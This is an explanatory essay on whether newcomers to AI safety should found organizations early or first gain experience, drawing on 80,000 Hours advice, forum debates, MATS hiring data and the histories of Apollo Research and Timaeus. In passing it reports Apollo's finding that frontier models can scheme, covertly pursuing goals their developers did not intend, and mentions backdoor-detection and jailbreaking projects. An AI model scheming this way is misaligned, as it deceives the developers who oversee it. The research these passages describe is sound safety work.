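# Whether newcomers to AI safety should found organizations early or gain experience first

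## The two routes and the usual advice

AI safety is the field that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research study how AI models behave and how to test or contain them, as do the safety teams inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. GovAI does policy research, and Encode campaigns for laws. BlueDot, ARENA and MATS train people for the field. Goodfire builds and sells tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd estimated that about 150 organizations promote AI safety.

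Outside the AI companies, philanthropy pays for most of this. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its technical AI safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page that recruits junior grantmakers. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also make grants, and venture investors back organizations with something to sell. A seed grant is the first money a new organization gets, before it has results to show.

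A newcomer is someone with less than about two years of full-time work in AI safety, even if they have had a long career elsewhere. Newcomers normally start with a course and then do a fellowship, a program of some months in which they work on a project under a mentor. MATS is one of the large fellowships. After that they look for a junior job under senior people, and they lead something only later. Part 9 of 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* (2026) describes a typical case. Bilal Chughtai left a PhD in cosmology after one week, took a job that improved his programming, studied machine learning on the side and went through a series of fellowships. He then got a job at Google DeepMind, working on interpretability with Neel Nanda.

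Skilling up first means taking these steps. Founding early means starting an organization without first holding a job at an established AI safety organization, so someone who founds one straight out of a fellowship has still founded early. The two founders people usually cite, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, both attended MATS.

For researchers, the years in a junior job are mostly a way to acquire research taste, the ability to tell which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. With luck, they also leave with a research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods that can occupy a team for a year or more.

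### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, and its pages are the closest thing the field has to a standard statement of the usual advice. *Founding new organisations* recommends the path to people who suit it and says it may be their best way to have an impact. But it says people without an idea for an organization should normally work in the problem area first, ideally in a generalist role at a small, fast-growing organization that already performs well.

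One reason is that good ideas tend to come from inside a field. In 80,000 Hours' experience, people who decide to be entrepreneurs before they have an idea often settle on one that sounds reasonable but isn't very good. Other people have usually taken the obvious ideas, and spotting a less obvious gap takes expertise or luck. 80,000 Hours thinks that someone who makes meeting people in the area their top priority can often gain the necessary knowledge and connections within about a year, though more is useful. This requires much less experience than becoming senior first, so the two routes are closer than that advice implies.

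The next reason is feedback and mentorship. A company learns from its revenue whether people want what it makes. A nonprofit often has no such signal, so a leader with poor judgement about priorities can miss most of what matters without noticing. 80,000 Hours' *Organisation building* adds that people who work on their own projects get less direct feedback and spread their effort thinly across many kinds of task, which makes it harder to become expert in any. On this view, many people learn more with a mentor close by than in the "sink or swim" of a startup.

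Donors also consider a team's track record when judging whether it has the skills to build an organization that works and grows. Part 7 of 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* (2026) treats these skills as one part of career capital, meaning anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later: skills, connections, credentials, character, and enough savings to live for a while without income. Building career capital should normally come first at the very start of a career.

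The statistics behind this advice support it less than they seem to. 80,000 Hours cites an average age of 40 for people starting software companies, and a success rate for older founders about twice that of younger ones. But these figures come from ordinary startups, and they measure age. A 40-year-old newcomer to AI safety would count as an older founder despite having no experience in the field. The figures are a reason to work somewhere before founding an organization, but they don't show whether that work has to be at an AI safety organization.

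Waiting also uses up working time, which matters especially to people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years. 80,000 Hours offers them a rough calculation. If someone with five useful years left spends one of them becoming 30% more productive, the remaining four yield 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of work, slightly more than the original five. In general, with T years left, a year of pure preparation is worthwhile only if it raises productivity by more than 1/(T − 1), which is 25% for someone with five years and 50% for someone with three.

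The sum assumes that the person contributes nothing while preparing and that every year counts equally. It also can't settle the choice between a job and founding, because people learn in both. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours soon after university, thinks he gained better career capital that way than he would have in investing, which he had considered. Sneha Revanur began organizing fellow students while in high school, and the network became Encode, which later sponsored SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI developers. 80,000 Hours presents both as examples of learning by doing. Both organizations survived, though, and Todd is assessing his own choice.

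80,000 Hours makes an exception to the usual advice for a few people, for whom founding fairly early could be a fantastic step. It is likelier to be one if relevant experts have responded well to the idea, if the person is excited about the idea itself rather than about being an entrepreneur, and if they understand that they will probably fail and have a backup plan. Incubators are programs that help people find an idea, co-founders and first funding. As a rule of thumb, someone who can get into a top one, such as Y Combinator, after six months to a year of work is probably on track. Otherwise, they should consider building skills another way.

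80,000 Hours admits a weakness in this advice on the same page. The organizations it would most like people to join have little capacity for mentoring, so they mostly hire people who already have a couple of years' experience and some knowledge of the problem. It suggests learning at any well-run organization, such as a tech startup, and moving to one of these organizations later. That teaches management well enough, but it won't do much to develop research taste in AI safety.

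### The dispute since 2023

People who argue for more founders are usually answering one of three questions: whether the field needs more organizations, whether newcomers should start them, or whether a particular person should start one now. Readers easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three. A field with many gaps might still do best if experienced people filled them. And a newcomer with a tested idea, a good co-founder and no job offer might be right to try, even if newcomers make poor founders on average.

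Hobbhahn opened the argument in September 2023 with *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He conceded the usual advice that in most normal circumstances it is much smarter to join an existing organization, get mentorship there and help it grow. But he argued that circumstances were not normal, because the number of capable applicants far exceeded the field's absorptive capacity, the number of new people that existing organizations can employ and supervise well.

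That is an argument for more organizations. Hobbhahn's case for less experienced founders relied on opportunity cost. If many of the people involved would otherwise contribute nothing to AI safety, the field loses very little even when more than half of the new organizations fail, and the staff gain skills. The argument depends almost entirely on that condition. A rejected applicant who would have received an offer six months later, or spent two years learning to manage people at a good software company, gives up a real opportunity by founding.

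His advice to individuals was more careful than the title suggests. He did not think everyone should found an organization, and he advised people already inside one to "stay where you are" in nearly all circumstances. He had just started Apollo and called the piece "certainly biased" for that reason.

Ajeya Cotra, who then ran technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied to Hobbhahn's post that the funder would be excited to support some new organizations, but that seeding them often led to complications, particularly with younger and less experienced founders. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to retrain. Her reply and the post are compatible on whether the field needs more organizations but differ on who should run them.

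In his November 2025 post, Kidd argued that AI safety researchers get more prestige, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers than founders and field-builders, who run training programs and other shared infrastructure. As a result, he said, talented people become researchers and would-be founders leave the field. He blamed the field's academic roots, grantmakers who had sometimes deliberately slowed young organizations down, and outlets such as the 80,000 Hours podcast, which in his view rarely feature founders who don't also do research. Kidd co-directs MATS and declared the conflict of interest. He also described the post as "a lot of hot takes" with less substantiation than he would like.

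He was right that the claim was poorly substantiated, since the post has no pay figures and no survey of status. Its main evidence is a list of successful founders in research-heavy roles, including Hobbhahn, but that pattern could also arise because research organizations need leaders who can do research. Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, replied that founding is already pretty high status, at least once the founder seems to have some momentum. The claim has better support for field-building. In *Building the field of AI safety*, a career review for 80,000 Hours, Aaron Gertler calls such work badly neglected because many qualified people choose direct work instead. That fits Kidd's account of the incentives but doesn't prove it, since people may also just like research.

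The replies to Kidd are more useful on whether newcomers should found organizations. Nanda also wanted more good founders, but he generally recommends getting some experience in the field first, and he doubted that loudly promoting founding to junior people would produce good founders. Another commenter, who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum where the post appeared, also favored more organizations, but he expected that encouraging young people to start them would mostly produce companies selling vaguely safety-related training environments to the big AI labs.

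Kidd answered that he had not primarily been addressing "junior" people. He thinks founding, like research, is best learned by doing, and that some researchers who could become great founders with practice are too discouraged to try. But he also thinks that strong researchers should found research startups, and that people without research skills have more opportunities in field-building, advocacy and products. He and Nanda therefore disagree less about research organizations than it seems from the thread.

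By then, funders were moving in the same direction as Kidd. On December 1, 2025, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. He was advertising for recruiters to headhunt founders. In 2026 Coefficient Giving went further with *Project Tailwind*, an open call for founders of "ambitious AI safety initiatives". Another of its recruiting posts, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), instead attributes the problem to a shortage of people to vet projects and find founders for them.

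None of this is a call for newcomers to found organizations. Project Tailwind asks for "exceptional people". 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) lists founders among the people the field lacks, but it also asks for more mid-career professionals. It mostly reports a conversation with Kidd, so it is not independent support for him, and 80,000 Hours has a small stake because new organizations create openings for its job board. Sudhanshu Kasewa, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, puts founders first in his list of talent bottlenecks, but the qualities he says the field most wants include context, domain understanding and good judgement, which newcomers are least likely to have.

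Todd discussed the choice again in May 2026, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. He saw important gaps and plenty of money for good organizations, but still thought founding was "maybe not the thing for most people". He also warned that entrepreneurial people tend to undervalue joining an existing organization, because building something from nothing is more satisfying than making someone else's organization 5% more effective, even when the 5% improvement does more good.

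## Whether existing organizations have room for newcomers

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn began his case for new organizations with Apollo's hiring. Although Apollo had no long track record, many more applicants met what he considered a reasonable bar than it could hire. He wrote that the applications to that one round would probably have been enough to start a handful of new organizations. He assumed that better-known organizations were turning away even stronger people, and he thought training programs were rejecting good ones too. Some of these people did independent research on a grant instead. Hobbhahn saw that as a stopgap, because it suits few people and almost nobody with a family or an established career will take the risk.

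He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low end roughly counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting a job, and the high end those who could do so within half a year with decent mentorship. He admitted that he had no "solid methodology" and based the range on his impressions of applicants and of people whom MATS and the large labs had rejected, plus conversations with others who were hiring. The factor of 20 assumes that mentors are plentiful. If they are scarce, the factor of 2 is closer to the relevant figure.

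Hobbhahn also doubted that existing organizations could grow fast enough. He compared the alignment problem with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which employed about 130,000 and 400,000 people, and concluded that a field of 100 to 500 people might have to grow a thousandfold. He wanted it to grow tenfold every two years because he expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier. He thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth in four years, but probably not in two. He called this part of his argument fairly speculative, and it relies heavily on a comparison with two engineering projects whose goals were much better defined.

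His last step was that little is lost when an organization fails if its staff would otherwise have contributed nothing. They could try to join another organization afterwards, and a large lab that wanted them sooner could probably hire them away. Without more safety jobs, some of them might end up making AI more capable instead. But for some newcomers the alternatives have changed since 2023. Hobbhahn hoped then that at least half of MATS fellows would one day find jobs immediately afterwards, and he thought the field wasn't even close. MATS now reports that 80% of those who attended before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring. That is a looser test than finding a job immediately, and MATS may well place its alumni better than most fellowships do. Still, someone leaving MATS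 can usually contribute without founding an organization, though perhaps not right away.

One reply to Hobbhahn's post illustrates both sides. A machine learning engineer who had led a team in industry described a year and a half of independent alignment research and rejections from many organizations, and wanted to start a new organization. A later edit adds that the post had led to "a good position". Employers had overlooked a strong candidate, but the candidate eventually found a job without founding an organization.

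### Objections to the capacity argument

Some people told Hobbhahn that the field needed good research agendas and people to lead them more than it needed organizations. He replied that research leadership can be learned. He knew many people who had never led research but whom he would trust to run an agenda for three to ten people, even if they made some mistakes. A new team could also spend its first year replicating other people's work, extending existing agendas or doing projects that other organizations wanted to outsource.

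Others said the shortage was of mentors. Hobbhahn agreed this was a huge bottleneck, but he thought many fairly junior people would make good mentors, for example because they had managed people in another field. Many of the most capable mentors worked at big labs and took on few newcomers. More organizations would give more people a place to learn mentoring. This could plausibly produce more mentors over several years, but it is unclear who would supervise a new organization's first hires.

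A capable founder could probably also be a middle or senior manager in an existing organization, and might do more good there. When a reader suggested this, Hobbhahn answered that it depends on how much managing the person would get to do, given how slowly organizations were hiring, and on whether any of them worked on a similar agenda. The second condition seems to me a good test of fit, but the first is weaker than it sounds.

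A large organization can create many jobs by growing a small percentage. One with 100 staff that grows by 10% adds ten people, as many as a team of five adds by tripling in size.

In a 2025 comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone wrote that anyone who just wants the field to grow should go to a big organization such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because these "can consume tons of talent". He wasn't recommending this, since he thinks the consequences would be quite bad in many cases. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field's growth by starting a research organization or training program, but he gave no figures.

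However, the companies' demand for talent may not extend to newcomers. Jobs putting safety methods into production at frontier AI companies require senior software engineering skills, and the companies fill them largely from their own engineering staff, as MATS learned from interviews in late 2025. Their safety research jobs are more open to outsiders.

The difficulty of growing may explain why smaller organizations with too many good applicants don't simply hire more of them. One of Hobbhahn's readers used to think new organizations were pointless because existing ones already have managers and an operations team, but concluded after talking to people at a few of them that growth is much harder than it looks. Bigger organizations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, coordination takes more effort, and one project's bad reputation can harm the others. Slowness and shared reputation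 are good reasons to split work among several small organizations, but the difficulty of management isn't, because a new organization needs managers too.

### How fast the field would have to grow

Kidd put numbers on the mismatch in 2025. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers working in the field grew only 1.25-fold. He wants the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. Something that grows by a factor *g* every year is *g*⁸ times as large after eight years, which gives the following:

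| Yearly growth | Size after eight years | What grows at this rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25-fold | 6 times | Researchers working in the field |
| 1.33-fold | 10 times | The low end of Kidd's goal |
| 1.78-fold | 100 times | The high end of Kidd's goal |
| 1.8-fold | 110 times | Applications to be a MATS fellow |
| 2.2-fold | 550 times | Applications to be a MATS mentor |

The low end is close to the current growth rate. In a field of 1,000 researchers, a round number for illustration, 1.25-fold growth gives 1,250 after a year and 1.33-fold growth gives about 1,330. The extra 80 people would fit into eight organizations of ten. Growth of 1.78-fold would add about 530 more people than the current rate, enough for 53 such organizations. These would be in addition to the new organizations already started each year, which *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses number in the low tens. Slightly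 faster hiring at existing organizations could therefore produce tenfold growth, but hundredfold growth would take either far more new organizations or a big change in how existing ones hire.

The application figures are weaker evidence of unused talent than they look. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, but a program can become more selective just because more people have heard of it. Habryka thinks the typical fellow has got worse, partly because MATS now attracts people who mainly want well-paid machine learning jobs. Kidd disagrees and points to rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. But he accepts that many mentors now care mostly about how well fellows carry out research, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether fellows understand AI risk.

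The growth in mentor applications is also some evidence against a shortage of mentors. MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 program. Some of the people it turned down may not have been good enough, and guiding a fellow for a few months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. But the field probably has some willing supervisors it isn't using.

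### What employers reported in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that supervision limits hiring comes from MATS's 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Even when an organization has money, each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops. Technical organizations therefore look for people who need little supervision. Hiring mistakes would do them serious harm, so they rely above all on the word of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate. Some larger organizations clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount prevented it. MATS describes its write-up as a synthesis of impressions, and it spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work.

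*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, from spring 2026, also says that technical research has many junior researchers and too few senior ones, and that research managers are particularly hard to find. MATS says its research managers guide, coordinate and support researchers, which someone can do well without being a great researcher. The review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, although many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

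Many fellowships also took fewer people than they had places for, so some applicants were rejected because they fell short of a standard, not because there was no room. The number of rejections therefore can't measure the shortage of places. Hobbhahn may still be right that the standard was too high. According to the review, hurried reviewers and imperfect selection methods probably turn away good people.

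The review found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Its author suspects that the field could use more, but thinks it could just as well have enough potential founders and too little infrastructure to support them. The author had been around AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on material from Kidd and MATS, so the review does not independently confirm the MATS interviews.

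Surveys of employers are more encouraging for people with experience elsewhere. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of leaders of top organizations. Several said that, outside technical AI research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship can give enough background to people who are talented or have one to three years of relevant experience. They struggled to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who know AI, among others. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently, and accepted a strong record from outside the field as evidence. BlueDot has an interest in this finding because it recommends its own course as the first step.

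Job advertisements look much worse for people at the start of their careers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to early-career applicants, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 advertisements specified a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. The sample is small, and organizations fill many posts without advertising, though the snapshot suggests this applies mostly to senior hiring.

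One of Hobbhahn's readers asked in 2023 why salaries were so high if there were so many good applicants. METR, for example, offered up to $503,000 a year in August 2026, when it had 35 staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money to become many times larger but couldn't find the people. The likely answer is that most of the surplus applicants are junior, while organizations bid against each other for people who can work without much help.

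New laws will probably add to that demand. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires outside audits of AI companies, and Massachusetts is considering a stricter one that would require independent evaluations of models about every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff such a regime. There may well be room for new auditing organizations, but they would face the same shortage of skilled people.

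### When AI does the junior work

The people MATS interviewed expected AI to make this imbalance worse. Experienced engineers notice and correct bad design in AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that someone later has to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

More recent tests fit that expectation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements in November. Models kept improving at tasks with checkable answers but remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

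Junior researchers have developed research taste partly by running experiments for someone who has it. If AI agents can run the experiments, a busy senior researcher has less reason to take on a beginner. Junior jobs then become harder to get, but they may be more valuable to those who get them, because they teach judgment, which AI doesn't yet supply. For everyone else, trying to gain experience first could mean another year of applications.

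Founding an organization gets cheaper because a small team with AI agents can do work that used to need more staff. But the founders still have to choose the problem and notice when the results are wrong, and newcomers tend to be weakest at both. Small teams that rely on agents also create fewer jobs, and Hobbhahn wanted new organizations largely for the jobs. However, most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected people who create entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, notes that most organizations have a founder of this kind. A newcomer who really has an idea for a new line of research is therefore in a better position than before.

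### Whether new organizations add supervision or use it up

If senior supervision is the scarce input, more organizations don't automatically mean more capacity, because they may employ more people by giving each of them much less supervision. To take made-up numbers, suppose a senior researcher who does nothing else can supervise four juniors well, at about ten hours a week each. If the researcher takes half a day a week from this to advise a new organization of five newcomers, the field loses 0.4 of a well-supervised place and gains five jobs, but each newcomer gets less than an hour of advice a week. This kind of arrangement is realistic, since Hobbhahn says most senior people are happy to give suggestions when asked.

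That can still be worthwhile if the five would otherwise have done nothing in AI safety and can learn from their own results, but not if they would soon have found supervised jobs or if their work needs constant correction. A new organization competes more directly with existing ones when it hires away an experienced researcher. The field then gains supervision only if that person supervises more people than before, which is possible for someone who mentored nobody at a large lab.

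Newcomers who have managed people elsewhere, such as someone who has run engineering teams for ten years, can already do much of a research manager's job. If they found an organization, they may add to the scarce supply of management from the first day. They could also relieve the shortage by taking a management job at an existing organization. The case for founding is therefore strongest if no existing organization will hire them as managers, or if none works on the problem they want to tackle.

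Organizations that don't do research compete less for senior researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found few programs that train people for operations and field-building, and reports that openings for these generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Newcomers who found organizations in these areas therefore miss less established training by starting early. They still need people who know the field well enough to tell them whether a project is worth doing, and the review finds those people scarce as well.

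A team of recent graduates who want to do research will almost certainly use up supervision at first. If the organization survives, its founders may be supervising others within a few years, and the field could gain more supervision than the team used. Hobbhahn's argument depends on this happening fairly often, but neither he nor Kidd offers any data on how often it does or how long it takes.

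## What an inexperienced founder lacks

Hobbhahn and Hoogland both attended MATS in the winter of 2022–23. Hobbhahn then founded the research organization Apollo, which launched in May 2023, and Hoogland founded Timaeus, which launched that October. Both had colleagues who knew much more than a typical newcomer does, although people cite them as proof that newcomers can found organizations.

### Who started Apollo and Timaeus

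Apollo Research opened in London with eight people, whom it described as having strong backgrounds in technical alignment research. Many had worked together before, and they already agreed on an agenda of detecting deception in AI models by testing the models' behavior and examining their internals. Hobbhahn was chief executive, Lee Sharkey led research and strategy, and Chris Akin ran operations. Hobbhahn was 27 when *Can we make AI safe?*, in the magazine Prospect, called him one of the field's leaders.

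Apollo Research raised money quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Manifund, which gives individual donors budgets to hand out, added $335,000 between August and December. By then Apollo had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

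Apollo now has around forty people. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and published the first evidence that frontier models can scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social mission, and raised money from investors. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it couldn't meet demand for its work at scale as a nonprofit. It now also advises governments and builds a tool that monitors AI coding agents.

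Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had spent a year on a health-tech startup before he realized he didn't care about it. He then attended MATS and worked as a research assistant in an academic lab. He had been in the field for about a year when he and his colleagues began planning Timaeus in June 2023. Stan van Wingerden, who took on operations and finances, had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Daniel Murfet, the research director, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In their first funding proposal, on Manifund, the team credited Murfet with dozens of papers and the original idea for their agenda.

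That agenda, developmental interpretability, studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics in which Murfet was already an expert. The first $143,000 came in August 2023 from four Manifund donors, including Kidd and Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $455,000 that autumn, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026).

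Timaeus had eight people by early 2025, and in June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Hoogland, van Wingerden and Murfet are all on the founding team. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant ever (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. It doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentorship, so it wouldn't hire someone as inexperienced as Hoogland was in 2022.

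Both founders were new to AI safety, but Hobbhahn had a team of alignment researchers and Hoogland had a professor. Both also had a former mentor among their early donors. One donor to Manifund's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, an appeal for Apollo, had mentored Hobbhahn and was confident that Hobbhahn could make a real attempt at the agenda. Newcomers who skip fellowships rarely have anyone who can vouch for them like this.

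Hobbhahn admired Hoogland's work before Timaeus launched. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* he wrote that he would give it $500,000 or more for a year if he had that much money to allocate. Hoogland is better treated as an example than as an advocate, because his advice is to do a fellowship and doesn't cover what to do afterwards. He told Hsu that MATS is the best place for people trying to enter technical AI safety research, and MATS's website quotes him calling it his "number one recommendation".

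### Research judgment

In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Nanda objects to early founding because founders lack the supervisor who can usually tell an employee that a project is bad. They must constantly judge what is best without mentors to defer to, and they often get no clear feedback from reality when they are wrong. He thinks the likely result is a mediocre organization. He doesn't think borrowing an existing research agenda solves the problem, since most attempts to found organizations in his own specialty look doomed to him. He considers field-building a bit less risky, but thinks it still takes strong connections and a sense of what will work.

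Nanda doesn't object to founders who know little about AI safety if they team up with someone who knows a lot. But he struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder. Another commenter asked whether Apollo had one. One person suggested Akin, but another pointed out that Nanda meant experience in AI safety and that Akin's LinkedIn profile didn't seem to show any.

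The exchange ended there, although Apollo's researchers were a more obvious answer than its operations chief. Whether they were highly experienced depends on the standard used. Hobbhahn estimated that the field had only 100 to 500 people in 2023, so a strong background in it could mean just a few years of work.

Timaeus is a harder case for Nanda's rule, though nobody raised it. Murfet knew the mathematics very well and had founded an online seminar community that discussed AI alignment, but his career had been in pure mathematics. If he counts as the experienced co-founder, the rule is partly about research experience, which people can bring from another field. That helps professors who want to switch to AI safety, but recent graduates would still need to find an experienced co-founder, such as a professor.

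Kidd replied to Nanda by citing Nanda's own career. When Kidd first approached him about mentoring for MATS, Nanda had relatively few papers and no significant experience of mentoring or field-building, and he has since become one of the field's most influential mentors. Kidd called it a bet he would take again. This is a good argument for giving junior people responsibility early, but MATS selected the fellows, housed them and ran the program, so Nanda could learn to mentor without also keeping an organization running.

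Kidd also wanted strong researchers to found research organizations, so the dispute was about field-building, advocacy and products, where he thought founders might learn on the job. A commenter replied that someone who doesn't understand the field shouldn't be building it. Kidd then conceded that the best field-building organizations probably came from people, including himself, who had done such work before, though he still thought the bar "might be surprisingly low".

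Kidd also wrote that Nanda may be unusually skilled at spotting doomed interpretability startups but isn't infallible, and that a healthy startup ecosystem has many small attempts that mostly fail. This argument doesn't depend on any particular founder being good, and it is a reasonable way for a funder to think. But a newcomer deciding whether to found something gets only one of those attempts. The approach also works only if people can tell which attempts have failed.

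Founders can create some of the missing feedback themselves. Timaeus began as a six-month project to test whether its agenda was viable. The team was mainly unsure whether anyone could estimate the central quantities of singular learning theory in networks large enough to matter, and whether structure forms in phase transitions, which are abrupt changes during training. After four months, Timaeus (2024) reported that researchers had estimated a key measure of complexity accurately in simple networks with up to 100 million parameters. Small language models learned in distinct stages, but these weren't necessarily fast, so the team began calling them developmental stages rather than phase transitions.

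Young organizations should test ideas this way, and it was possible here because the theory made predictions that could turn out wrong. But the tests checked whether the science worked, not whether it would make AI safer, and Timaeus (2025) wrote that until recently it hadn't been able to apply its research directly to safety. A founder can get clear answers to technical questions for a year or two and still not know whether the organization is useful.

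Founders also need judgment to choose a problem. One of Kidd's critics argued that the best reason to found an organization is that everyone else has neglected a problem, and that founders can't find neglected problems by circulating pitches and asking for feedback, because the people they ask haven't noticed them either. On this view, the field doesn't need a fifth company that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Kidd replied that there were only three or four decent-sized ones and plenty of risks to specialize in. Apollo's history supports him. ARC Evals was already testing models when Apollo launched, and Apollo argued that a second, somewhat independent team would be worth having even if it did nothing different. A newcomer who joins a known line of work needs less original judgment, but still has to do the work well.

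### Management

Management is easier to learn than research judgment because the mistakes show up sooner. If a founder forgets to arrange payroll or hires someone unsuitable, somebody will usually notice within weeks or months. A team can work on a poor research agenda for years before anyone notices. People can also learn management outside AI safety, as van Wingerden did.

Before starting Apollo, Hobbhahn worried that operations would be the bottleneck, but a few months in he no longer did. He wrote that many good operations people wanted to work in AI safety, provided the job wasn't just the tasks nobody else wanted. New organizations can also use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives grants for them and handles some administration. Apollo used Rethink Priorities and Timaeus used Ashgro.

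However, a fiscal sponsor can't decide how fast an organization should grow. In its launch announcement, Apollo said it could use at most $4–6 million on top of its existing funding, but by June 4 it had increased that figure to $7–10 million after rethinking its hiring. The donor who had mentored Hobbhahn worried that Apollo might be growing too quickly. Apollo planned to wait a few months before hiring because it had started with an unusually large team. One of the original members soon left on good terms for another opportunity, a sizable loss for a team of eight.

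Timaeus had the opposite problem. After four months it had six people but too few senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. It paid well below the usual rates for AI safety research, and its money would run out in October. It later asked Manifund donors for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that the organization never built one of the proposed tools, a detector for hidden backdoors in models, and that someone else independently completed a similar project. Timaeus also dropped a project on jailbreaking, which means getting models to ignore their safety training. It blamed the lack of money and ordinary changes of plan.

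None of this caused either organization to fail, which somewhat supports Hobbhahn's view that people can learn to lead as they go. But this evidence comes only from organizations that survived. A team with less patient donors, or without a trading firm's former technology chief to look after the finances, might not have lasted long enough to learn.

Running an organization well doesn't guarantee that it does the right work either. One of Kidd's critics called MATS the most impressively well-run organization he had encountered, but also thought it had filled up with mentors working on easy, useless problems. Kidd disagreed and said that MATS relies on a committee of experts to choose its mentors. If people can still disagree about this after a program has run for several years, a first-time founder shouldn't take smooth operations as a sign of impact.

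### Harm from weak organizations

Investors in an ordinary startup can lose only what they put in, so they can back risky founders and wait for one big success. A commenter on Kidd's post argued that AI safety is different because an organization can do as much harm as good. Suppose a funder backs ten organizations, and one does 20 units of good while the other nine do nothing, for a total of +20. If two of those nine instead do 12 units of harm each, the total is −4, and the funder would have done better to back nobody.

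Kidd thinks this overstates the danger. He replied that a small safety startup can hardly make things much worse, because so many people are already working to make AI more capable. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company and for a toxic advocacy group. The disagreement is mostly about how often harm occurs and how large it is, which neither side had measured.

Habryka, like 80,000 Hours, worries that safety organizations lack a market signal of whether their work is useful. An organization that does useless research can survive as long as donors like it. He therefore wants founders to have their own understanding of the strategic situation and their own way of noticing mistakes. He thinks they should develop and demonstrate both by writing publicly or by spending a substantial period with a mentor who has done so. Kidd agrees that founders should work through their ideas with others,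 but he doesn't think this has to mean publishing research or writing on forums.

Another commenter said that funders, the big AI companies, and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area take the market's place. A founder who wants to grow will tend to do what these groups like. Kidd liked the comment and listed what MATS does about the problem, such as choosing some mentors for their unusual views and making staff declare conflicts of interest. He expected a larger field to be more diverse. So far, the largest grants come from one place, and Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Coefficient Giving will be the organization's only funder to start. Newcomers are probably more exposed to this pressure than experienced founders, because they have less basis for telling a funder that it is wrong.

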